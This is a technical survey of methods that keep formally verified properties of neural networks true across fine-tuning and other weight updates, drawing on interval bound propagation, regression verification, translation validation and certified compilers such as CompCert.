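# Constraining model updates so that verified safety properties provably survive fine-tuning

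## The question: which weight updates keep a proved property true

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using numbers called weights, which are set during training. For some networks, researchers can prove that the outputs obey a stated rule for every input of a certain kind. For example, they might prove that a drone's network never classifies the path as clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Such a proof holds only for the exact weights used in it, but developers continue to change the weights to teach the model a new task or correct a mistake. Research on provably safe updates looks for weight changes that are guaranteed to preserve the proved property.

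*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its safety behaviour. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 138 models trained in this way with the eight chat models they came from, and found that 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than before. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) notes that the obvious remedy, re-examining the whole model after each change, is often impractical because it takes too much computing, causes delay or requires original data that is no longer accessible.

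### Weights and the ways of changing them

In a standard network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of offsets b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. This function is commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Let θ be the vector of all the weights and offsets in the network. Any change to them is a vector u of the same length, and the new network has weights θ + u.

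Fine-tuning is further training that starts from θ and uses a new, usually much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning alters every weight, so each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, needs as much storage as the original. To avoid this, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W₀ and add the product of two smaller matrices, giving W₀ + BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. Training adjusts only B and A. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as found in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. With r = 1, B and A together have 24,576, and Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two could be enough.

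A change of this form is a low-rank update, but its low rank does not limit its size. The product BA generally touches all 151 million entries, and nothing in the construction keeps them small. Low rank does not protect other behaviour either. Cao and colleagues studied 138 models, 120 of which came from LoRA with r = 16. Of those 120, 66 became more compliant, out of 84 that did so across all the models.

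A model edit has a narrower purpose. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, altered individual facts stored in a language model by making rank-one changes to weights in its middle layers. *When control meets large language models* (2026) defines the general aim as making the model give the new answer on the chosen input and closely related ones, while leaving its predictions on unrelated inputs unchanged. Researchers usually measure whether the unrelated predictions stay the same, but seldom prove it. According to *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), the usual scores average over hand-picked neighbouring prompts, and an update can look local on average while completely rewriting the answers in one slice of the inputs. A change on inputs that the update was not meant to affect is called spillover.

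### Proving instead of testing

Testing a network on many inputs can miss the ones it gets wrong, and so can a determined search for them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small image classifier and a picture of a handwritten eight. They ran a standard attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst picture the attack found as an eight, but an exhaustive search within the same limits found one that it classified as a two.

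A proof also covers the inputs that were not tested. The statement to prove is called the specification. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give its general form: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. In an early case, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLU units, for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. One property was the rule about close aircraft in the opening example. Another was that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

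This process does not check whether the specification is the right one. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks that a language model writes from a set of rules, gives the example of an outdated tax schedule. The method would certify a network against the current schedule, but it would also certify one against the outdated schedule.

### Three strengths of specification

The easiest specification to check is a list of inputs with the required answers. You can check a single fixed network by running every input on the list, but when the weights may vary, there are infinitely many networks to run. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) deals with this case. It certifies families of weight edits that can be combined in any way without changing a language model's predictions on a reference set, and it does so without testing each combination.

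A specification can instead require good behaviour on average over a distribution of inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take a score φ that is low when the model does well, such as one minus its accuracy, and require its expected value to stay at or below a limit δ. Since nobody knows the true distribution, they estimate the average from N held-out examples and leave a safety margin. For a score between 0 and 1 and a permitted chance of error β, a margin of √(ln(1/β) / 2N) is enough. With 10,000 examples and β = 1%, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. A model can meet the limit and still fail on some inputs, and those may all be among the inputs that matter most.

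The third kind requires the right behaviour on every input in a region. The aircraft properties are of this kind. *Verification of the learned model*, practical guidance by Grese and Pasareanu, gives another example, in which a network classes a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast, and the proof shows that no input within a distance δ of a given "fast" case is classed as "slow". Grese and Pasareanu note that such proofs usually cover only small regions around individual points. A region proof therefore guarantees the right behaviour on every listed input inside the region, but it constrains an average over real inputs only to the extent that those inputs also fall there.

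### Sound methods, complete methods and interval bounds

A verification method is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Liu and colleagues define the terms this way. They treat soundness as indispensable but allow completeness to be traded for speed.

The ReLU causes this trade-off. Each unit is either on or off, and fixing the state of every unit makes the network a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states, and for 300 units that number has 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Their method is complete, and it is workable in practice because it can ignore many of the units during its search.

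Interval bound propagation is the simplest of the sound but incomplete methods. It starts from a lower and an upper limit on each input and works out guaranteed limits for each layer in turn. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 2. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and one output, y = h₁ − h₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 4, and the ReLU leaves that unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The lowest conceivable output pairs the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 0 − 2 = −2, and the highest is 4 − 0 = 4. The method has now proved that y never falls below −3, say, for any of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

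It cannot prove that y never falls below −1, although that is true. Its lower bound of −2 combines h₁ = 0, which requires x₁ and x₂ to both be 0, with h₂ = 2, which requires x₁ to be 2, so the two values cannot occur together. A complete method would split the problem at the second ReLU. Where x₁ is at least x₂, y equals 2x₂, and elsewhere it equals x₁ + x₂. Neither expression is ever negative, and the true range of y is 0 to 4.

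In larger networks the slack accumulates. When the interval for a unit straddles zero, as it does for h₂, the method has to allow for both the on and the off state. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting loss of precision compounds from layer to layer until the final bounds are often too loose to prove anything. Interval bounds do take little compute, about as much as running the network twice, and Gowal and colleagues used them in training to produce networks with tight bounds. At the 0.1 pixel limit they cut the share of handwritten digits without a proof of correct classification from 3.67% to 2.23%. On a shrunken version of the much harder ImageNet photographs, with a far smaller pixel limit, the share was still 93.87%.

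Even a sound method usually reasons about exact real numbers, but computers round them. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding determines whether they count.

### The question in exact form

Suppose the weights θ meet a specification. The question is which classes of updates U preserve this property, meaning that θ + u meets the specification for every u in U. A proof that a given U does so, made before anyone fine-tunes the model, is an advance guarantee.

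In the toy network, suppose the specification is that y never falls below −3, and fine-tuning changes only the weight of −1 that multiplies h₂ in the output. If the new weight is −1 + u, the worst input is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, where both hidden units equal 2 and the output is 2u. The specification therefore survives exactly when u is at least −1.5. Interval bounds put the lowest output at 2(−1 + u), so they certify only updates with u of at least −0.5. The certified set is smaller than the true one, but every update in it is safe because the bounds are sound.

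Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues apply the same requirement to a whole training procedure. They call a procedure safe if the average score stays within the limit δ whatever dataset it is given. Because the dataset may come from an adversary, the definition includes no requirement about performance on the new task. The definition also covers the empty dataset, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the starting model must already meet its specification. Repairing a model that fails its specification is a separate problem, in which the weights have to change.

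If a model passes verification, allowing no updates, so that U contains only zero, trivially preserves the property. At the other extreme, a network's architecture can guarantee a property whatever the weights. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves this for a monotonicity property of one special kind of layer. The layer keeps the property at every step of training, under any optimiser and any data, with no verification and no limit on the optimisation. This is the ideal case, but it requires an architecture that guarantees the desired property, and it is hard to see what layer would force a chat model to refuse harmful requests.

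Useful guarantees for ordinary networks lie in between, and they have to leave room to learn. Enlarging U can never worsen the best result obtainable inside it on a new task, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest certified weight region they can find around θ, using an optimisation with interval bounds on the weights. But a region's size only imperfectly predicts how well the network can perform on the next task. In one of their runs, the region was still growing after 1,000 steps, yet the regions that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early on. The later growth was apparently mostly in weights with little influence on the output.

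### A guarantee in advance or a check afterwards

The alternative is to fine-tune without constraints and then check the finished model. This check only has to cover one known set of weights, so it can approve updates that an advance guarantee would have excluded. In the toy example, the update u = −1.2 is harmless but lies outside the set that interval bounds certify. A complete method applied to the new network would pass it.

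The drawback is that verification must be repeated after every update, and a failed check comes only after the training is done. In the 2026 competition, where each task pairs one network with one specification, the time limits for all 3,618 tasks add up to 147.5 hours per tool. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, has 18 tasks with a combined limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. Easy tasks finish before their limits, but GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many weights as that classifier.

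With an advance guarantee, most of the proving is done before training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues timed their method on a small network learning two handwritten-digit tasks one after the other. Ordinary training took about 16 seconds, and training with the guarantee took about 43. They attribute most of the difference to the one-off computation of the region of weights where the property is proved to hold, but by their own figures this took 13 seconds, a little under half of the extra time. Much of the rest presumably comes from projection, which moves the weights back to a nearby point inside the region whenever training carries them out. Any later update that stays inside the region needs no new proof. However, the region excludes many harmless updates, so the developer has fewer to choose from.

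Some methods fall between the two. *Where Did the Update Go?* has developers declare before training where behaviour may change, but it still checks after the update, certifying the limits on the inputs the model serves. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reduces the computation such checks need by starting from the case splits that worked for the old network. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) comes closest to an advance guarantee. It verifies the network with an interval around each weight, keeps the result for as long as the weights stay inside, and rebuilds the intervals when they leave. Wider intervals allow larger updates but loosen the bounds, and past a certain width the method can no longer confirm the property.

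## How software proofs survive changes to a program

Ordinary software has the same problem. A proof about a program applies to one exact text, which changes whenever programmers fix faults or add features. Each time a compiler translates source code into machine instructions, it also rewrites the whole program, often reordering or removing steps to make it faster. Leroy warns in *Compiler verification for fun and profit* that a compiler bug can invalidate what people have proved about the source code.

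Computer scientists have three main methods for preserving proofs when a program changes. Regression verification proves that a new version of a program behaves like the old one. Translation validation checks the output of each compiler run against the source program, and certified compilation proves the compiler itself correct.

### Regression verification: the old version as the specification

Programmers commonly run the old and new versions of a program on a stored set of test inputs and compare the outputs. In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin proposed proving that the outputs agree on every input. They observed that programmers seldom write formal specifications, because describing what code should do can be as hard as writing the code. Their method uses the old version as the specification.

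Any tool that verifies single programs can attempt the proof, once someone merges the two versions into one program:

```
i = any input
assert old(i) == new(i)
```

The tool then tries to prove that the assertion can never fail. Strichman and Godlin used CBMC, which turns a C program with a limited number of loop iterations into a logical formula and searches for an input that makes the assertion fail.

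Merging alone makes the problem bigger, since the tool now has two programs to analyse. The savings come from the code that stayed the same. Suppose both versions use a long function, shipping, that nobody has edited:

```
old:  return price + shipping(weight)
new:  s = shipping(weight);  return s + price
```

The tool replaces shipping in both versions with the same uninterpreted function U, which is assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. It then must prove that price + U(weight) equals U(weight) + price. This is true for any U, so the tool never analyzes the code inside shipping. In real C code, the function may also read and write global variables, which count as inputs and outputs too.

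The replacement is sound, because a result that holds for every possible U also holds for the real function. But it discards information about what the function computes. If the old version calls a function on x, the new version calls it on −x, and the function returns the absolute value, the outputs are equal but the tool cannot prove it.

An edit to a function also affects the functions that call it, and their callers in turn, so none of them count as unchanged. Godlin and Strichman's tool RVT therefore starts with the functions that call no others and works upwards, as *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification* (Veitsman, 2016) describes. When RVT proves an edited function equivalent to its old version, it replaces both versions with the same symbol and moves on to their callers. Strichman and Godlin wanted the effort to depend on the difference between the versions,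 including its effects on callers, rather than on the size of the program.

No algorithm can decide whether any two given programs are equivalent. Godlin and Strichman (2013), in *Regression verification*, still expect proving two versions of a program equivalent to be easier in practice than proving that a program meets a specification, for three reasons. Nobody has to write the specification, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and the equality of the two versions supplies the assumption that most proofs about loops and recursion need.

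### The proof rule for recursion

A recursive function calls itself, so the tool cannot finish with the functions it calls before starting on the function itself. Veitsman illustrates the solution with two ways of computing the greatest common divisor of two nonnegative integers, shown here in condensed form, where % gives the remainder of a division:

```
gcd1(a, b):  if b == 0 return a
             else return gcd1(b, a % b)

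gcd2(x, y):  if y > 0 return gcd2(y, x % y)
             else return x
```

Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, adapted a rule that Tony Hoare had published for single recursive procedures. For two functions f and f′ it reads:

If (calls to f and f′ agree) ⊢ (the bodies of f and f′ agree), then f and f′ agree.

"Agree" means that equal inputs give equal outputs, and ⊢ means that the right side can be proved from the left. To apply the rule, RVT replaces the recursive calls in both functions with the same symbol U. The body of gcd1 then returns a if b is 0, and U(b, a % b) otherwise. The body of gcd2 returns U(y, x % y) if y is positive, and x otherwise. These results are the same for equal nonnegative inputs. Neither body contains recursion after the replacement, so a tool can always decide whether they agree. RVT treats loops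 the same way, after rewriting them as recursive functions.

The argument is by induction, so it is not circular to assume the result for nested calls. A call that terminates contains finitely many nested calls. The innermost ones make no further calls, so the proof about the bodies covers them directly, and the result then extends outwards one level at a time. The restriction to nonnegative integers is necessary because, for the inputs 5 and −1, gcd1 returns −1 and gcd2 returns 5.

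The rule fails when the two functions make different calls. Veitsman gives two versions of the factorial function, one that stops at n = 1 and one that stops at n = 0. For n = 1, the first returns 1 and the second returns 1 × U(0). U(0) is actually 1, but the tool must assume it could be any number. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022) handles some mismatches by unrolling, which means replacing a recursive call with a copy of the function's body until both functions make the same calls. But if one function sums an array from the front and the other from the back, no amount of unrolling makes their calls match.

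### How much equivalence guarantees

The rule proves partial equivalence, which means that the two versions return the same output for the same input if both terminate. A new version that never terminates is therefore partially equivalent to every old version. Godlin and Strichman (2008) define stronger notions to exclude such cases. Mutual termination means that one version terminates exactly when the other does, and full equivalence combines this with partial equivalence. Reactive equivalence, for programs such as operating systems that may run indefinitely, requires the same sequence of outputs for the same sequence of inputs. The paper gives separate proof rules for mutual termination and reactive equivalence.

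Only one of their six notions is decidable, and only when the variables have finite ranges. It compares the versions up to a fixed number k of loop iterations and nested calls, so it misses a difference that first appears in iteration k + 1.

Even full equivalence preserves the old version's faults. Sayedoff and Strichman concede that this makes it a weaker notion of correctness than meeting a specification. If someone has proved that the old version's outputs meet a specification, full equivalence guarantees that the new version's outputs do too. But it is much stricter than necessary, because the new version has to match the old one even where the specification allows several answers. Strichman and Godlin left open which variables to compare in order to preserve a particular property.

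Requiring equal behaviour everywhere also rules out any intended change. Conditional equivalence requires equal outputs only on certain inputs. For example, when a programmer adds an optional feature, the two versions should agree whenever the feature is off. Relational equivalence requires a different stated relation between the outputs, such as that the new output is never smaller than the old one. Both fit fine-tuning better, because fine-tuning is meant to change some of the model's behaviour.

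### Finding the connection between two versions automatically

Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, removed one of RVT's main limits. RVT always assumes the same connection between two recursive functions, namely that equal inputs give equal outputs. Their tool, Rêve, searches for a suitable connection, which they call a coupling predicate. One of their examples adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n in two ways:

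```
g1(n):     if n <= 0 return 0
           else return g1(n-1) + n

g2(n, s):  if n <= 0 return s
           else return g2(n-1, n+s)
```

The second function keeps a running total in s, so its calls have different arguments from those of the first, and RVT fails. Rêve inserts a placeholder for the unknown relation between the two functions and passes the resulting logical conditions to a solver. Eldarica, one such solver, found in about three seconds that g1(n) + s = g2(n, s). Setting s = 0 gives the desired equivalence. The solver needed only this simple relation between the functions, not the formula n(n + 1)/2 for what they compute.

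Felsing and colleagues tested 23 equivalent pairs of programs and nine pairs that differed. With Eldarica, Rêve proved 20 of the 23 pairs equivalent and found a genuine counterexample for each of the other nine. RVT proved eight of the 23. The programs were tiny, with 16 to 53 lines per pair, and used only integer variables, without arrays.

Some pairs also needed human help. One optimised program counted the digits of a number four at a time instead of one at a time. Rêve could prove it equivalent to the old version only after someone rewrote the old version to repeat its loop body four times.

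Three of the test pairs count against the hope that the effort depends only on the difference between versions. Felsing and colleagues took a pair with 22 lines and embedded it in larger programs whose added code was identical in both versions. Rêve's time rose from 3.9 seconds to 5.7 seconds at 32 lines and 8.0 seconds at 42 lines. Three pairs are too few to show how the time would grow in large programs.

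A proof that runs out of time usually leaves nothing behind. Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury, in *Partition-Based Regression Verification*, avoid this by dividing the inputs into groups and verifying one group at a time. Their example is a program that outputs i if i is positive and 0 otherwise. A programmer changes it to add 1 to i first. The inputs then fall into three groups:

| Input | Old output | New output |
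|---|---|---|
| i < 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| i > 0 | i | i + 1 |

The method runs both versions on a random input and works out the conditions under which other inputs would behave the same way for the same reason. These conditions define a group of inputs, and the method negates them one by one to reach neighbouring groups. If it stops early, the guarantee still holds for the groups on which it has already shown the versions to be equivalent. The groups also show gaps in testing. For example, the test inputs −1 and 1 exercise every path through both programs but miss the special case i = 0.

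### Translation validation: checking every run of the compiler

*Translation Validation*, by Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, proposed checking each translation after the compiler produces it, instead of proving the compiler correct in advance. They argued that such a proof "freezes" the compiler's design, because even a minor revision means redoing the proof. Checking the output avoids this problem because the check does not depend on how the compiler works. A compiler's input and output are usually in different languages, so the paper also supplied a common way to describe what both programs do, which is needed to compare them.

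Their example is a program in SIGNAL, a language for systems that respond continuously to inputs. It reads a number, counts down to 1, and then reads the next number. For the inputs 3 and 5 it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The compiler translates it into C code that does the following, with Z starting at 1:

```
repeat forever:
  h = (Z <= 1)
  if h:  read F;  N = F
  else:  N = Z - 1
  write N
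  Z = N
```

One step of the SIGNAL program corresponds to one full iteration of this loop. Pnueli and colleagues describe both programs as transition systems, each with a set of variables, a condition on the initial state, and a relation between each state and its possible successors. They define a mapping from states of the C program to states of the SIGNAL program. Just before the last line of the loop, the variables have the same values as in the SIGNAL program. At every other point, the mapping treats the visible variables as absent, which SIGNAL permits.

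The C program refines the source if every execution of the C program, seen through such a mapping, is a possible execution of the source. The source may also allow behaviour that never occurs in the C program. The proof is again by induction. Every initial state of the C program must map to an initial state of the source, and every step must map to a permitted step, possibly an idle one. An invariant describes the states that the C program can reach, so the proof can ignore impossible ones.

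No algorithm can find a mapping and an invariant for every pair of programs. Pnueli and colleagues could automate the search because their compiler always generates loops with the same structure. Their analyser produces either a counterexample or a detailed proof. A separate program checks the proof, and it is simple enough for people to verify almost by reading it.

### Validating an optimising compiler

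*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applies the idea to the GNU C compiler, gcc, which changes code much more heavily. Its validator compares the program before and after each stage of compilation. It first expresses the effect of each block of instructions as a formula, which removes superficial differences such as the names of temporary variables or the order of independent steps.

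It then needs a simulation relation, which lists matching points in the two programs and the equations that hold between their variables there. One of Necula's examples, simplified here, fills an array:

```
before:  for i = 0 to n-1:  a[i] = g*i + 3

after:   r = 3
         for i = 0 to n-1:  a[i] = r;  r = r + g
```

The compiler replaced a multiplication in each round with a faster addition. The equation to check is r = g·i + 3 at the start of every round. It holds in the first round, when i = 0 and r = 3. If it holds in one round, r grows by g before the next round, which gives g·i + 3 + g = g·(i + 1) + 3, so it holds again. Both loops therefore write the same values.

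The proof also assumes that writing to the array never changes g. Gcc and the validator both rely on this assumption, but Necula notes that it could be false because nothing keeps i within the array's bounds. A validator can miss an error when it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the compiler.

Ideally the compiler would supply the simulation relation. Necula wanted to leave gcc unmodified, so his validator infers the relation by matching the branches of the two programs. He ran it while gcc compiled its own source code (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). Checking a stage took about four times as long as running it. On gcc's own code, the share of conditions the validator could not prove ranged from 0.01% for instruction scheduling to 3.5% for a stage that removes repeated computations.

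Most of these failures were probably false alarms, but a person has to examine each one to find out. For some optimisations, about 10% of functions triggered a false alarm. The validator detected two known bugs in an earlier version of gcc. One of them was in loop unrolling, the validator's weakest area, where it raised three false alarms along with the real one in a program of only 100 lines.

### Certified compilation: one proof for every program

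CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the behaviour of the programs it translates. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes the version that translates a large subset of C into instructions for PowerPC processors, which are popular in aviation. The central theorem is:

If the compiler successfully compiles a source program S into a program C, then every behaviour of S that is not an error is also a behaviour of C.

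Comp is the compiler, which returns either OK with a compiled program or an error message. A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs and whether it terminates or runs forever. It does not include speed or memory use, so the compiler may change those. The theorem does not cover source programs that go wrong, for instance by dividing by zero. This exception permits useful optimisations, such as removing a division whose result the program never uses, even if the division would have caused a crash.

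The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. A compiler that rejects every program satisfies it trivially, and Leroy calls such a compiler "verified, although useless". The proof rules out silently wrong output, but people still have to test whether the compiler accepts the programs they care about. Similarly, banning all weight updates would preserve a model's verified safety properties but make fine-tuning impossible.

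Preserving all behaviour is often more than the user requires. In *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), Leroy also gives a weaker condition, in which ⊨ means "meets the specification":

S ⊨ Spec ⇒ C ⊨ Spec

Suppose the specification is to print a prime number. If the source program S prints 7 and the compiled program C prints 11, the compiler has changed the behaviour but preserved the specification. The question about weight updates has the same form, with the old and new weights in place of S and C. Preserving only the specification allows more changes than preserving all behaviour, but the proof then covers only that specification, and a new one may require a new proof. A compiler that preserves all behaviour preserves every specification on that behaviour, including those not yet written.

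### Building the proof from small steps

Leroy proves each stage of the compiler correct by simulation. He defines a relation between the states of the original program and the states of the translated program, and shows that it holds at the start. He then shows that whenever the original takes a step, the translated program can take a step with the same inputs and outputs, after which the relation holds again. By induction, the two programs behave alike throughout.

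Register allocation, the stage that assigns a program's variables to the processor's few storage slots, shows what such a relation looks like. Take a program with three variables, and a translation that keeps all of them in one register r:

```
before:  x = a + 1;  y = x * 2;  return y

after:   r = r + 1;  r = r * 2;  return r
```

The relation requires a variable to equal r only if the program will still read it, because a, x and y have different values and cannot all equal r at once. At the start that means a = r, after the first step x = r, and after the second y = r. Each step preserves the relation, so both programs return the same value. If the last instruction returned y + a, the program would still have to read a at the end, so a could not share the register with x and y.

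In some stages, the steps of the original and translated programs do not match one to one because the compiler removes or adds instructions. The simulation can then allow the original to take a step while the translated program takes none. But if the original took silent steps forever while the translated program took none, only the original would run forever. Leroy rules this out by choosing a quantity that cannot decrease forever and requiring it to decrease each time the translated program might not take a step.

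CompCert has 14 stages, and Leroy proves separately that each one preserves behaviour. If the first stage preserves behaviour from S to an intermediate program I, and the second from I to C, then together they preserve it from S to C. The weaker condition on specifications composes in the same way if every stage preserves the same specification.

The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. Of those lines, 14% define the compiler's algorithms and 76% belong to the proof of correctness. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran on average 12% slower than gcc's at its second optimisation level, and more than twice as fast as gcc's without optimisation.

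### A proved check can replace a proved compiler

Leroy left CompCert's graph-colouring program unproved and instead proved the correctness of a check on its output. The compiler uses colouring for part of register allocation, which assigns variables to storage locations. Each point in the graph is a variable and each colour is a storage location. Two points are connected if their variables cannot share a location, so connected points must have different colours. Good colouring methods are hard to prove correct, but a finished colouring is easy to check. If the check fails, CompCert stops compiling.

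The same approach works for an entire compiler. Let Validate(S, C) be a validator with a proof that it returns "true" only when C preserves the behaviour of S. Put it behind any compiler Comp:

```
Comp'(S):  if Comp(S) fails, report an error
           otherwise let C be its output
           if Validate(S, C) is true, return C
           else report an error
```

The combination Comp′ is itself a verified compiler. It returns C only when the validator returns "true", and the proof about the validator guarantees that C is then faithful to S. At worst, a bug in Comp makes Comp′ report errors. Leroy recommends this approach where the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. An unproved validator gives a weaker guarantee, because it might accept a wrong translation.

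Proof-carrying code is a variant in which the compiler returns the compiled program together with a proof that it meets a stated specification, often that it never accesses memory it should not. The recipient verifies the proof with a proof checker, so they do not need to trust the compiler or the sender. The original method does not compare the compiled program with its source. It suits properties simple enough for the compiler to prove by itself. More complex properties require a proof about the source program that the compiler can carry over to the compiled program.

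### When the proof happens, what it covers and what remains to trust

Certified compilation corresponds to a guarantee made before a weight update, while regression verification and translation validation correspond to checks made after it. Comparing a new network with an old one resembles regression verification. Certified weight regions resemble certified compilation in that one proof covers many later changes.

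| Method | Time of the proof | Coverage | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression verification | After each edit | Two given versions, on all inputs or on a stated part of them | The verification tool, and the old version unless someone has verified it separately |
| Translation validation | After each compiler run | One source program and its translation | The validator or its proof checker, and the descriptions of both languages |
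| Certified compilation | Before the compiler is used, and again after changes to it | Every program the compiler successfully translates | The descriptions of both languages, the proof assistant, and any unproved parts of the compiler |

A validator that has itself been proved correct combines the two kinds of guarantee. It needs only one correctness proof, done in advance, but it still has to run on every translation and may reject some.

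Leroy considers the language descriptions perhaps the most delicate item in the last column. If CompCert's formal definition of C differs from what programmers understand by C, the theorem is still true but doesn't guarantee what they expect. In the version he describes, users also have to trust the parser that reads the source code, the assembler and linker that produce the executable, and the software that turns the Coq development into a working compiler.

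## What carries over from programs to networks and what does not

Applying the software methods to fine-tuning rests on an analogy with five parts:

- The old version can serve as the specification for the new one.
- A small change needs only a small proof.
- The proof can treat unchanged parts as black boxes.
- Whoever makes the change intends to preserve what the program does.
- There is a property to preserve in the first place.

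Each of these is weaker for networks than for programs, though several have usable substitutes.

### The old version as the specification

Requiring a fine-tuned model to be fully equivalent to the original would forbid the changes that developers want from fine-tuning. Programmers have a similar problem. Lahiri notes in *Differential program verification* that procedures rarely stay equivalent after a bug fix, a new feature or even a refactoring, which should reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Strichman and Godlin wanted the user to decide whether each difference was a bug or a legitimate change. But a single edit can produce exponentially many differing examples, so they planned to let users describe the allowed changes symbolically.

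One substitute is conditional equivalence, which requires the old and new versions to match only on a protected set of inputs. For networks, this needs some tolerance, because the outputs are real numbers and almost any change to the weights shifts most outputs slightly. For example, a classifier might be required to choose the same label as before, or to keep its scores within 0.01 of the old ones.

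Another is relative correctness, which Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Assertion Checking*, applied to bug fixes. A new version is relatively correct if there is no input on which the old version passes and the new one fails. Their main example copies text from one place in memory, src, to another, dst:

```
old:  while (*src != 0 && i < size - 1)  copy one character
new:  while (i < size - 1 && *src != 0)  copy one character
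then, in both versions, write a final 0 to dst
```

The symbol && means "and", and C skips the second test if the first fails. When size is 0, the old version reads from src before it checks the size, even if src points to memory the program must not touch. The new version checks the size first, so it skips that read.

To prove the new version safe by itself, someone would have to state how large the two memory areas are, how they relate to `size`, and what stays true in every iteration of the loop. The relative proof needs no assumptions about the inputs. It puts an unspecified test, `Valid`, before every memory access and shows that the new version accesses only locations that the old one also accesses. The tool can automatically find the facts it needs, mainly that corresponding variables in the two loops are equal at the start of each iteration.

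Lahiri and colleagues proved seven small fixes relatively correct this way, and only one of them needed an extra fact written by hand. They also checked 127 versions of seven C programs for null-pointer errors, following each loop for only two iterations. Checking each version by itself raised warnings for 110 of them, while the relative check raised warnings for 50. The relative check does not report a fault that is present in both versions. In the copying example, for instance, both versions write the final 0 even when size is 0 and there is no room for it.

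The definition transfers easily to networks. Let φ(x, N(x)) mean that the output of network N on input x is acceptable. A new network N′ is relatively correct if, for every x in the region of interest,

φ(x, N(x)) ⇒ φ(x, N′(x)).

If N is proved correct on the whole region, the left side is always true, and relative correctness is the same as the original specification. Relative correctness becomes useful when the old network is only mostly correct, because it forbids new failures without requiring the old ones to be fixed. It is stricter than a limit on average accuracy, since a model that corrects 50 mistakes and makes 50 new ones keeps its accuracy but is not relatively correct.

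If each version in a series of updates is relatively correct with respect to the one before, the last is also relatively correct with respect to the first. *Relative correctness* (2016) uses the term for a partial order of programs, with the fully correct ones at the top. Because the order is partial, an update that fixes some failures but introduces others produces a network that is neither above nor below its predecessor.

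### Small changes and small proofs

Suppose a programmer edits one line of a program that sets ticket prices:

```
old:  if age < 18:  price = 5      new:  if age < 18:  price = 4
      else:         price = 8            else:         price = 8
```

A proof that adults pay 8 still holds after the edit, because the edited line never runs for adults. You can see this by reading the condition before that line.

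In the toy network from earlier, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and y = h₁ − h₂. Its output y is never negative when both inputs are between 0 and 2. Raising a single first-layer weight from 1 to 1.1, so that h₂ = ReLU(1.1x₁ − x₂), makes this property false. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, h₁ is still 2, but h₂ rises from 2 to 2.2 and y falls from 0 to −0.2.

The ReLU does act a little like the "if" in the program. For about 45% of the possible inputs, x₂ is at least 1.1x₁, so h₂ is zero in both networks and y stays the same. But the same change to the weight between x₁ and h₁ would alter y wherever x₁ is positive. In a deeper network, an altered unit typically feeds every unit in the next layer, and those feed every unit in the layer after. Fine-tuning usually alters many weights at once, so it changes the output for nearly every input. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* also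 contrasts edits to programs, which are often local, with network updates, most of which change the weights across one or many layers.

Merging the two versions and comparing their outputs, as regression verification does, also works badly with tools built for single networks. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports a test in which the old and new networks were identical. One verifier, DeepPoly, could not prove them equal however long it ran, and another, ReluVal, ran out of time after several hours. Interval bounds can lead to such a failure. In the toy network, they put y between −2 and 4 in each copy, which shows only that the difference lies between −6 and 6.

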